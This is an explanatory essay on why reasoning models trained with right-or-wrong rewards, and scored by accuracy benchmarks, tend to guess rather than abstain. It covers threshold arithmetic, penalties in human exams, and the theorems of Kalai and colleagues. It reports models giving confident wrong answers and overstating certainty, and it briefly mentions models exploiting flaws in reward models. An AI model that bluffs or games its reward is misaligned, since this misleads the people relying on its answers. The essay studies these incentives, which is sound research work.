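# Guessing incentives and overconfidence in reasoning models trained on right-or-wrong rewards

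## Reasoning models, right-or-wrong rewards and the terms of the problem

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what comes next. Some of their statements are plausible, specific and false, and researchers call these hallucinations. Hallucinations predate reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before the final answer. But reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning that rewards a right answer and gives no reward for a wrong one or for "I don't know". This reward rule appears to favour guessing.

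Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example of a chatbot guessing. They asked it for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the preprint's first author, and told it to reply with the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The chatbot gave these dates even though the prompt allowed it to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying "I don't know" or saying that the question cannot be answered.

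The chatbot was DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, so the example doesn't show that reasoning training causes hallucination. DeepSeek-R1, which is a reasoning model, did no better on a similar question. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it gave an invented title and a wrong year. It did better at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. Reasoning step by step helps when the answer can be worked out, which isn't possible for a birthday. Newer products still hallucinate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, opens instead with the acronym PGGB, for which ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion.

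### From predicting text to checking answers

Developers build reasoning models in stages. In pretraining, they fit a model to an enormous body of text by having it predict each next token, usually a word or part of a word. The resulting base model produces text that resembles its training text. That text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, so nothing in this stage separates true statements from false ones. Spelling follows patterns, so a large base model seldom misspells. A birthday that appears only once, in an obituary, follows no pattern, but a date usually follows the words "was born on", so the base model will supply one.

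Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on examples of good responses and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For several years, the scores usually came from a second neural network that imitated human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly released models, replaced that network with a checking program and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The reward was 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Of the roughly 30,000 training prompts, half were mathematics problems with known answers and half were instructions where a program can test whether the response complied.

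DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took the idea further by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without fine-tuning it first and constraining only the format of its reasoning. During training, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its responses also grew much longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps. These results make a strong case for right-or-wrong rewards, which any proposal to change them has to take into account.

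### One question, from prompt to reward

A training question might be "How many positive divisors does 720 have?", whose answer is 30. The training program inserts the question into a template that tells the model to give its reasoning first and then its final answer in a marked box. The program then samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts. DeepSeek-AI drew sixteen for each question. In a hypothetical group of sixteen, five rollouts might end with 30 in the box, ten with another number, such as 24 or 36, and one with "I can't determine this".

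A short program now finds the box in each rollout and ignores the rest. It may tidy up what it finds: *One RL to See Them All* (2025) describes a checker that parses the answer into a normalized form before comparing it, so that two ways of writing one number can match. Then it compares the result with the stored answer. *Physics-R1* (2026) writes out the whole reward in one line, which in plain notation is

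r(y, x) = 1 if Match(ExtractBoxed(y), g(x)), and 0 otherwise,

where x is the question, y the rollout and g(x) the reference answer. This is a binary reward. In the example five rollouts receive 1 and eleven receive 0. A rollout that reached 30 through two mistakes that cancelled out receives 1. A rollout with flawless reasoning and a slip in the last line receives 0. The abstention also receives 0, the same as an answer of 24, and since the update raises the probability of rollouts that beat the group's average and lowers that of the others, training pushes the abstention down together with the errors.

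Adding a format reward or a negative reward for failure does not reduce the incentive to guess, because an error and an abstention still earn the same reward. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, but correctly formatted errors and abstentions earn it equally. Some implementations give a failed rollout −1 instead of 0. In the general form that *F-GRPO* (2026) sets out, however, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so "I don't know" also receives −1. A ternary reward would separate the two by placing abstention above error and below a right answer.

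Even a checker with no bugs returns 0 for "I don't know" on a question the model had no real chance of answering, because its design makes no allowance for declining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, therefore seems too generous to RLVR. It calls the absence of reward-model error the key advantage and says the only failure mode is a solution that passes the check without being truly correct.

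### Where human preferences come in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, differs in that it rewards how an answer looks as well as whether it is right. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well with the reward model, which scores the whole text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists length, bullet points, agreement with the user and broad but vague content among the features that reward models overvalue. The direction of a bias can vary between reward models. With correctness held fixed, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones can penalize them.

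Expressed certainty is one of those features. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored statements with and without markers of confidence. Plain statements averaged 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements expressing certainty and −1.86 for statements expressing doubt. The human annotators had marked down doubt but had not favored certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred responses with a high confidence score, and *BiasReducer* (2026) still lists a preference for assertive language as a bias of reward models.

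The RLVR checker grades only the final answer, so "Certainly 30" and "30, though I may have miscounted" earn the same reward if the box holds 30. RLVR therefore does not reward an assured tone, at least not directly, whereas preference training may. Most released models have been through both, so it is hard to tell which one made a model sound sure. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that more steps with them could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward model. Because R1 had even this much preference training, an assured wrong answer from it is not, by itself, evidence about right-or-wrong rewards.

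### Confidence, calibration and error

Confidence here means a probability of being right. Researchers infer it from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, or they ask the model to state it in words or numbers, which is called verbalized confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which days are more likely to be wet. One who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

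Overconfidence is confidence, stated or acted on, that exceeds the actual rate of being right, so a model can be overconfident without stating a figure. Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to four reasoning models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and told them in each question how much credit they would get for abstaining. When abstaining earned 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, all four models gave so many wrong answers that each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

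A hallucination is generally a plausible false statement presented as fact. In short-answer tests, researchers count wrong answers given when the model could have abstained, which is a narrower category and easier to measure. This count includes blind guesses, such as a guess at someone's birthday, as well as answers that had a 90% chance of being right but happened to be wrong. No sensible change of incentives would remove the second kind, because answering was the better choice.

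### Three faults that can occur separately

Writing on this subject often conflates three faults: answering when the model should abstain, stating too much certainty, and varying too little between samples. A hypothetical model shows that they are separate.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about historical dates and told to answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Its answer has an 80% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 25% chance on the other 40. A version with none of the faults answers the 60, states 80% confidence in each answer, and abstains on the 40. If it is asked one of the 60 questions ten times, it gives the right date about eight times and other dates about twice, so a user who compares the replies can see that it is unsure.

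If only the decision to abstain changes, the model now answers all 100 questions. It attaches "about 25% sure" to each of the forty doubtful answers, and gives many different dates when sampled repeatedly. Its calibration is perfect and its samples vary as they should, but it still produces about thirty wrong answers that the instruction told it to withhold.

If the abstentions are restored and only the stated certainty changes, the model again answers only the sixty questions, and its samples still disagree about as often as before, but it calls every answer 99% certain. About twelve of the answers are wrong. Although the model has answered exactly the questions it should have, a reader who relies on the 99% figure will be misled about all sixty.

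Finally, suppose the model answers the right sixty questions and gives its confidence as 80% each time, but ten samples of any one question all give the same date. That date is right on 48 questions and wrong on 12. The abstentions are sound and the stated confidence is accurate, but the samples no longer disagree. This defeats a common way of detecting errors, which is to ask again and see whether the answer changes. Researchers track how varied a model's sampled outputs are with a measure called policy entropy.

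Real models may well have all three faults at once, and one may worsen another, but each has to be measured separately. A binary reward also affects each fault differently. It directly affects whether a model answers or abstains, but it does not depend on the certainty the model states, which is outside the boxed answer. It can affect variety only by repeatedly reinforcing answers that already succeed.

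### What is in question

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) suggests that because no reward signal applies to declining, optimization selects for producing answers, and that this tendency carries over to tasks where declining would have been correct. The carry-over is doubtful and has to be tested by experiment. RLVR trains mostly on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers, and a model could in principle learn always to answer those while still abstaining on questions about people's birthdays.

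It is better established that the relative size of rewards can determine whether a model answers or abstains. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding "I don't know" as well as right answers. They could predict whether the model would keep answering by checking whether its success rate times the reward for a right answer exceeded the reward for abstaining. No run that met this condition ended with the model abstaining on nearly everything. The experiment does not show that binary rewards make models guess, because the risk it examined was too much abstention.

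Whether a right-or-wrong reward teaches models to guess is one question, and how much of the observed hallucination results from that is another. An experiment in which a binary reward lowers abstention would help answer the first but might not help much with the second, because hallucination has other causes. Base models make things up before any reward training, and preference training adds pressures of its own. Benchmarks scored on accuracy also contribute, but less directly than rewards, which change the model itself. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations"; they influence which methods developers adopt and which models they release.

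## When guessing beats abstaining, and what human examinations show

Someone unsure of an answer can give it anyway or abstain. Which choice earns more points on average depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how many points a wrong answer loses. This calculation is much older than language models. Examination boards have long used a version of it, so there is a good deal of evidence on what people do when wrong answers lose points.

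### The correctness threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. Let p be the probability that the test-taker's best answer is right. Answering then earns 1 with probability p and −L with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining earns 0 for certain, so answering pays when this expression is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, or

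p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. A test-taker whose p equals t has the same expected score from guessing as from abstaining. The table gives t for each of the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiment, along with the expected score of an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold t | Expected score of a 60% answer | Better choice at 60% |
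|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | abstain |

The penalty L must grow quickly as the threshold t approaches 100%. Solving the formula for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 99% needs a penalty of 99 points.

When L = 0, guessing beats abstaining if the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a guess always exists, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. If the list of possible answers is finite and at least one of them is right, their probabilities must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has some chance of scoring, while an abstention has none. For a stranger's birthday that chance is about 1 in 365, so a guess is worth less than three thousandths of a point on average, but a wrong guess loses no points.

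Any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes that guess a bad one. But a penalty that small has almost no effect on the guesses more likely to mislead people, where the test-taker has some reason to favour an answer that is still probably wrong. For abstaining to be the better choice at a 30% chance of being right, the penalty L has to exceed 0.43.

An examiner can set the same threshold without deducting marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then answering earns p on average and is the better choice when p > t. With t = 0.75, a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer score 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the deduction scheme with L = 3. Every total changes by the same rule, so both schemes rank a given set of answer sheets in the same order. The same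 arithmetic applies to a ternary reward in training.

### Chow's option to reject

The idea comes from pattern recognition. Kalai and colleagues credit a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also traces the cost-based model to it. The main ingredients were already in Chow (1957), which looked for the best possible design for a machine that reads characters. It gave separate weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, where the machine declines to name the character.

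*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the general form of Chow's rule, under which answering is worthwhile if the chance of error is at most (cost of abstaining − cost of a right answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer). In the examination scheme, a right answer has a cost of −1 because it is a gain, an abstention costs 0 and an error costs L. The largest acceptable chance of error is therefore 1/(1 + L), so the smallest acceptable chance of being right is 1 − 1/(1 + L), which is again L/(1 + L).

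A test-taker following Chow's rule needs to know only whether its chance of being right exceeds a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two possible labels, where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection. The classifier should then name a label only if that label has more than an 80% chance of being right, so it doesn't matter whether the chance is 88% or 96%. A somewhat overconfident model can therefore still abstain on exactly the right questions, provided its errors in confidence don't move it across the threshold. Close to the threshold, a small error in confidence can change the decision, but this does little harm because answering and abstaining have nearly the same expected penalty there.

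### Formula scoring

Multiple-choice examinations have their own version of the error penalty, called formula scoring. For questions with k options, the score is

S = R − W/(k − 1),

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Blanks count for nothing. The alternative, number-right scoring, is simply R, which is the same as grading on accuracy.

The penalty for each error is thus L = 1/(k − 1), and putting that into the threshold formula gives t = 1/k, the chance of picking the right option blindly. With five options, the penalty is 1/4 and the threshold is 1/5. A candidate who guesses blindly on twenty such questions can expect four right and sixteen wrong, for a net gain of 4 − 16/4 = 0.

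Under formula scoring, a blind guess neither gains nor loses points on average, but a guess based on any partial knowledge gains some. A candidate who can rule out one of the five options and guesses among the other four gains 1/16 of a point on average. Ruling out two raises the gain to 1/6, and ruling out three raises it to 3/8. Someone who is 30% sure of an answer should give it, even though it will be wrong seven times in ten. Guessing can help even when a candidate can't rule anything out. Akyol, Key and Krishna point out in a VoxEU column that a candidate may find all five options plausible but not equally so, and the favourite will then have more than a 20% chance.

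The usual justification for the formula assumes that candidates either know the answer or pick at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". But he proposed a different assumption, under which formula scoring was clearly better than number-right scoring, and called for studies to test that assumption.

A deduction also doesn't reduce the effect of luck if candidates guess anyway. It removes the average gain from guessing, but one candidate will still get seven of the twenty guesses right and another only two. The score becomes less noisy only if candidates leave blanks. Much of the benefit of formula scoring therefore depends on candidates abstaining when the points alone give them no reason to.

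### Which examinations dropped the penalty, and when

The best-known examination that penalised wrong answers was the SAT, the American college admissions test, which had five options per question and deducted a quarter of a point for each error. Inside Higher Ed described candidates playing "strategy games" over how many options they had to eliminate before a guess was worthwhile. By the arithmetic above, guessing raised their expected score once they had eliminated one option, or without eliminating any if they thought one option more likely than the others.

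The College Board first dropped the penalty from its Advanced Placement (AP) examinations, which are for high-school students taking college-level courses. It announced that from May 2011 the multiple-choice score would be the number of right answers (College Board, 2010). Its reasons were mostly administrative. It described both scoring methods as valid and explained that the programme's growth required more versions of each examination, according to the announcement reproduced in Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*. A spokesperson told Silver Chips, in *College Board changes scoring of AP exams*, that counting only right answers made it easier to compare the difficulty of different versions.

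The SAT followed a few years later. The College Board announced the change in March 2014, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014), and it took effect in March 2016. The new test also had four options per question instead of five, according to the University of Delaware's *Meet the new SAT*, so the average value of a blind guess rose from zero to a quarter of a point. The university advised candidates never to leave a question blank.

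Neither change is much evidence that penalties fail to reduce guessing. The Associated Press (2014) report on the new SAT said the old penalty "discouraged guessing", and the Advanced Placement announcement did not dispute the validity of formula scoring.

Medical schools have been more attached to formula scoring. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* describes it as widespread in the medical progress tests of the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom. A progress test covers everything a graduating doctor should know, and students take it repeatedly from their first year, when they can't answer most of it. They can mark a question mark instead of an answer. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes the Dutch test, which has 200 questions and is taken by roughly 10,000 students four times a year. A wrong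 answer to a question with k options loses 1/(k − 1) points, so the penalty ranges from a full point for two options to a quarter of a point for five.

The case for keeping the penalty there is partly educational. *The progress test of medicine* argues that students should learn that they cannot know everything, and accepts that the method may disadvantage those who are less inclined to guess. *The don’t know option in progress testing* presents a choice between two kinds of measurement error, because formula scoring biases scores by students' attitude to guessing, while number-right scoring adds random noise. Its results counted against the option for measuring knowledge, but it still saw some value in teaching first-year students to acknowledge what they don't know.

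### Who leaves questions blank

Candidates leave many questions blank under formula scoring, and doing so tends to lower their scores. If they cared only about their average score, they would leave hardly any blank.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave 406 people twenty history questions from practice tests for the SAT subject examinations. She removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four, and told some participants that they would lose a quarter of a point for each wrong answer and others that they would lose nothing. Even with the penalty, a blind guess gains 1/16 of a point on average, so no one could raise their expected score by skipping a question.

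Without the penalty, all but one of the 102 participants answered every question. With it, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84. Presenting the questions as an SAT reduced skipping in both groups, but the gap remained. Baldiga then made everyone answer all twenty questions and state, for money, how likely each answer was to be right. Men and women did not differ in confidence, and women were still more than twice as likely to skip a given question after she controlled for whether they knew the answer. She also measured attitudes to risk by offering gambles with the same stakes as the questions. According to the published abstract of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, risk preferences explained less than half of the gap. Among participants with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

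A mathematics contest in Madrid used the other form of the rule, in which a blank earns credit. *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2018) analysed 9,906 tests from three years of the contest. Each test had 25 questions with five options and gave 5 points for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A blank earned 0 in the first thirteen questions and 1 in the last twelve. Dividing the scores for the last twelve by five gives 1 for a right answer, 0.2 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is 20%, the same as the old SAT's.

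In the first part, where a blank could never help, contestants left 0.65 questions blank on average, and about 80% of the boys and 74% of the girls answered everything. In the second part the average rose to 4.82 blanks out of twelve, with boys leaving 4.51 and girls 5.40. The wider gap lowered the girls by about ten places in the ranking. It was concentrated among the stronger contestants, and in a survey after the test, risk aversion explained more of it than lack of confidence did. But the survey measured risk aversion by asking contestants how sure they had to be before answering, which is close to asking whether they skip questions, so Baldiga's gambles are better evidence on the cause. The organisers kept the difficulty of the two parts similar, but the questions that rewarded blanks always came last, so tiredness or lack of time could account for some of the rise in blanks.

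Rewards and penalties may affect people slightly differently, even though they are equivalent in theory. Iriberri and Rey-Biel cite work by Espinosa and Gardeazabal showing that the equivalence holds only for candidates who are indifferent to risk, and that risk-averse candidates leave more blanks under a penalty. This makes sense if candidates care about raw points, because a deduction widens the gap between a right answer and a wrong one, but it makes less sense if they care only about rank, because the same answers produce the same ranking under either scheme.

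The best figures for a high-stakes examination come from Turkey. Akyol, Key and Krishna modelled answers to the university entrance examination, which had five options and a quarter-point penalty, and estimated how sure candidates had to be before they answered. Their VoxEU column reports a threshold of about 26% for high-ability men and 27% for high-ability women, compared with the 20% that would maximise the average score. Weaker candidates required less certainty. These estimates come from a model of behaviour, since no one asked the candidates for their probabilities, but they suggest that the strongest candidates, who had most to lose, behaved fairly close to the 20% rule.

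The gender gap is not universal. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, a later analysis of Turkish admissions data, found that women skipped significantly more questions only in the quantitative track, and that within that track the gap reversed in literature. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, by Funk and Perrone, reports a field experiment on a microeconomics examination with more than 500 students at a Spanish university, in which the questions that carried penalties were varied at random. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected who answered but not overall scores. It seems safer to conclude that people differ in their willingness to guess, and that a penalty lets this difference affect scores, than to conclude that penalties always harm women.

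### What removing a penalty changed

The main real-world case is Chile's national college entrance examination, which dropped its penalty for wrong answers. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) compares results before and after the change. The gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and gaps in scores also narrowed, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. Other changes at the same time could have contributed, but the result matches Baldiga's experiment, where chance differences in knowledge between the groups are much less of a concern.

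Akyol, Key and Krishna found less cause for concern in Turkey. When they simulated the examination without its penalty, the proportion of men among the top scorers hardly changed. The difference between a cut-off of 26% and one of 27% matters only on questions where a candidate's best answer falls between the two, and the expected gain from answering those is about 0.08 of a point. Removing the penalty did make the selection less precise, since lucky guesses lifted some weaker candidates and the top scorers were therefore less able on average. Raising the penalty from a quarter of a point to a full point improved the selection about as much as lengthening the examination from 45 questions to 70.

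These results are compatible, because how much a penalty distorts scores depends on how far candidates' own thresholds for answering are from the one the rule implies, and on how much they know about the questions they skip. The Dutch medical schools tried to measure this knowledge by asking students for their best guess on each question they had marked "don't know". Counting the guesses raised the number of right answers, and *The progress test of medicine* takes this as a sign that students had held back partial knowledge. However, some of the increase would have come from chance alone.

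### From candidates to models

The same threshold applies to language models, because it depends only on the scores and the chance of being right. The finding that an examination score partly measures willingness to guess also applies to them. Two models with the same knowledge will get different accuracy scores if one abstains, just as two of Baldiga's participants did.

Exam candidates and models learn about the scoring rule in different ways. A candidate reads the rule, decides how to behave during the exam, and can go back to saying "I don't know" afterwards. A model in reinforcement learning usually gets no description of the reward, and the habits it learns in training persist when someone later asks it for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in exam mode for this reason, and their open rubrics are meant to give a model the scoring information that a candidate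 reads on the front of the exam paper.

Telling models the scoring rule may not be enough to stop them from answering too often, though. The four reasoning models that Kalai and colleagues tested were given the rule and still answered too often, whereas human candidates who know the rule tend to be cautious.

Attitudes to risk are the part of the human evidence that applies least to models. Examination candidates may dislike losing a quarter of a point more than they value the chance of gaining a whole one, and this dislike explains much of their abstaining. The Madrid contestants left two-fifths of the later questions blank under a rule that gave a risk-neutral contestant almost no reason to leave any. Reinforcement learning ordinarily maximizes the average reward, so a safe 0 has no advantage over a gamble that averages 0.

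It would therefore be a mistake to train a model with a penalty copied from an examination. If training worked as intended, a deduction of a quarter of a point would produce a model that answers whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The formula behind that deduction is even less useful for questions without listed options. Treating a birthday as a question with 365 options gives a penalty of 1/364 of a point, which only cancels the expected gain from a blind guess. A developer who wants a model to abstain unless it is at least 75% likely to be right has to deduct three points for an error, or give an abstention three-quarters of the credit for a right answer, because the model has no natural caution to make up for a weaker incentive.

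## The argument that accuracy-based evaluation rewards hallucination

Kalai and colleagues use the threshold formula, which gives the value of a guess on a single question, in a wider argument about why hallucinations persist in models that developers have worked hard to correct. The argument has four premises. First, pretraining produces false statements even if every statement in the training text is true. Second, abstaining is never the best response under binary grading. Third, most influential benchmarks use binary grading. Fourth, developers choose data, methods and models partly by their benchmark scores, which favours models that guess.

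The support for these premises is uneven. The claim about abstaining has a complete proof, but the claim about pretraining has a proof only for an idealised setting. The claim about benchmarks rests on a survey of ten benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues give no data for the claim that scores steer development, although three of the four worked at OpenAI. The conclusion depends on that claim as much as on the theorems.

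The argument also became narrower between its two versions. In the abstract of the September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues wrote that models hallucinate "because the training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". In the title of the *Nature* version, from April 2026, they claim only that evaluating for accuracy incentivizes hallucination, which leaves more room for other causes. The *Nature* version also adds an experiment on four reasoning models and replaces the preprint's "explicit confidence targets" with open rubrics, which are questions whose text gives the scores for errors and abstentions.

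### Generating text is harder than judging it

A model trained only on true text need not produce false text. A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would one that only repeated its training documents. A proof that pretraining causes errors therefore has to rely on some property that ordinary base models have and these programs lack, in this case a weak form of calibration.

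The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Half the items in the judging test come from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. It accepts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

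generation error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to the texts above the cut-off.

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. This explains the factor of two. If the judge rejects valid texts, the training distribution has placed some of its probability below the cut-off, and a model with a small δ places about the same amount there. There are only |V| valid texts, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so hardly any of this probability can fall on them and the rest must fall on errors.

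The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as an example with birthdays shows. Suppose the model never saw a person's birthday in training, can't abstain, and gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The judge therefore rejects every date, which is right for the errors and wrong for the true date. Since the true date makes up half the test, the misclassification rate is 50%. No text lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks one of the 365 dates at random is wrong 364/365 of the time, which is also about 99.7%.

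The way pretraining works is a good reason to expect a small δ, though it doesn't prove that any particular model has one. Pretraining minimises a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to the text that occurs. If the model gave too much or too little probability to all the texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up together would lower the loss, so training should make that correction if the model is flexible enough. As evidence of a small δ, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated.

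None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product, as the preprint explicitly says. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large. Post-training can move a model in that direction, so the remaining question is why it doesn't move it far enough.

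### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how often a base model errs on facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues extend a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, adding questions and abstentions to it. In the new setting each question has a single right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so a model can't infer one answer from another. Let N be the number of training examples, s the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and m the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

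error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The reasoning comes from an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the number of things seen only once in a sample to calculate roughly how much the sample has missed. Suppose a model's training text mentions 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. The chance that the next mention would be of someone new is then about 20%. The training text contains no information about these new people's birthdays. If the model abstained on all of them, it would output "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which counts as miscalibration. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated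 model learns to abstain only about as often as abstentions appear in the text.

The 20% figure leaves out the correction terms. For birthdays, 2/m subtracts about half a percentage point. The term that depends on N subtracts about 12 points with a million training examples, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, it is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can produce a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is at most about s, so no stronger general bound is available in this setting.

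The theory leaves many hallucinations unexplained. Country capitals appear so often that s, the share of facts seen once, is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong, which fits the theory. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other papers' bibliographies, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may well be right, but this explanation does not depend on s.

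Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the 2024 theorem treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. This assumption suits the publication date of a novel better than it suits chemistry, where known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible than others. They trained models on materials science and genomics data with different shares of facts that appeared only once. Models trained with a higher share correctly predicted more results that they could not have seen. Cutting rare facts from the training data to reduce hallucination might therefore also reduce a model's useful guesses.

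### A test on small models

The main empirical test is by Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in *PNAS* in February 2026. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film entries listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, then generated 10,000 entries of its own. An entry counted as a hallucination if it combined real names incorrectly. Miao and Kearns controlled the share of facts that appeared only once by varying how often entries repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

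This supports the direction the theory predicts more than the bound itself. If every fact appears once and half the output is false, the inequality can hold only if miscalibration is around 50 percentage points. Miscalibration did rise with the share of once-seen facts, but Miao and Kearns say they used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two sizes of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Models again tended to hallucinate less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. The theory also implies that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated, so they repeated some training examples to make the models overconfident about those facts. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on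 direct factual prompts stayed roughly the same, whereas it kept improving slowly in ordinary training. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%, a difference the theory doesn't predict.

The *Nature* version describes these results as largely corroborating the relationship. That seems fair for the general trend, although the models were small and learned the facts in short, artificial training runs. The review also seems not to have been independent of the theory, since *PNAS* lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Institute of Technology, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

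### Why abstaining never wins under binary grading

The argument for the premise about abstaining is much simpler. Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, gives at least one response 1, and gives every abstention 0. A test-taker who doesn't know the answer doesn't know which binary grader is in use, so it assigns a probability to each possible grader. Observation 1 is that, whatever these probabilities are, abstaining never achieves the highest expected score.

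The proof is the same one given for L = 0. Every possible grader accepts some answer, so at least one answer has a chance of scoring, and an abstention has none.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it also covers models that reason at length or search the web. Search may find the answer more often, but when it fails, a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention. The proof does require that a right answer exists. If a question has no right answer and every response scores 0, guessing and abstaining tie. Some tests, such as BBQ, a test of social bias, count declining as correct. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

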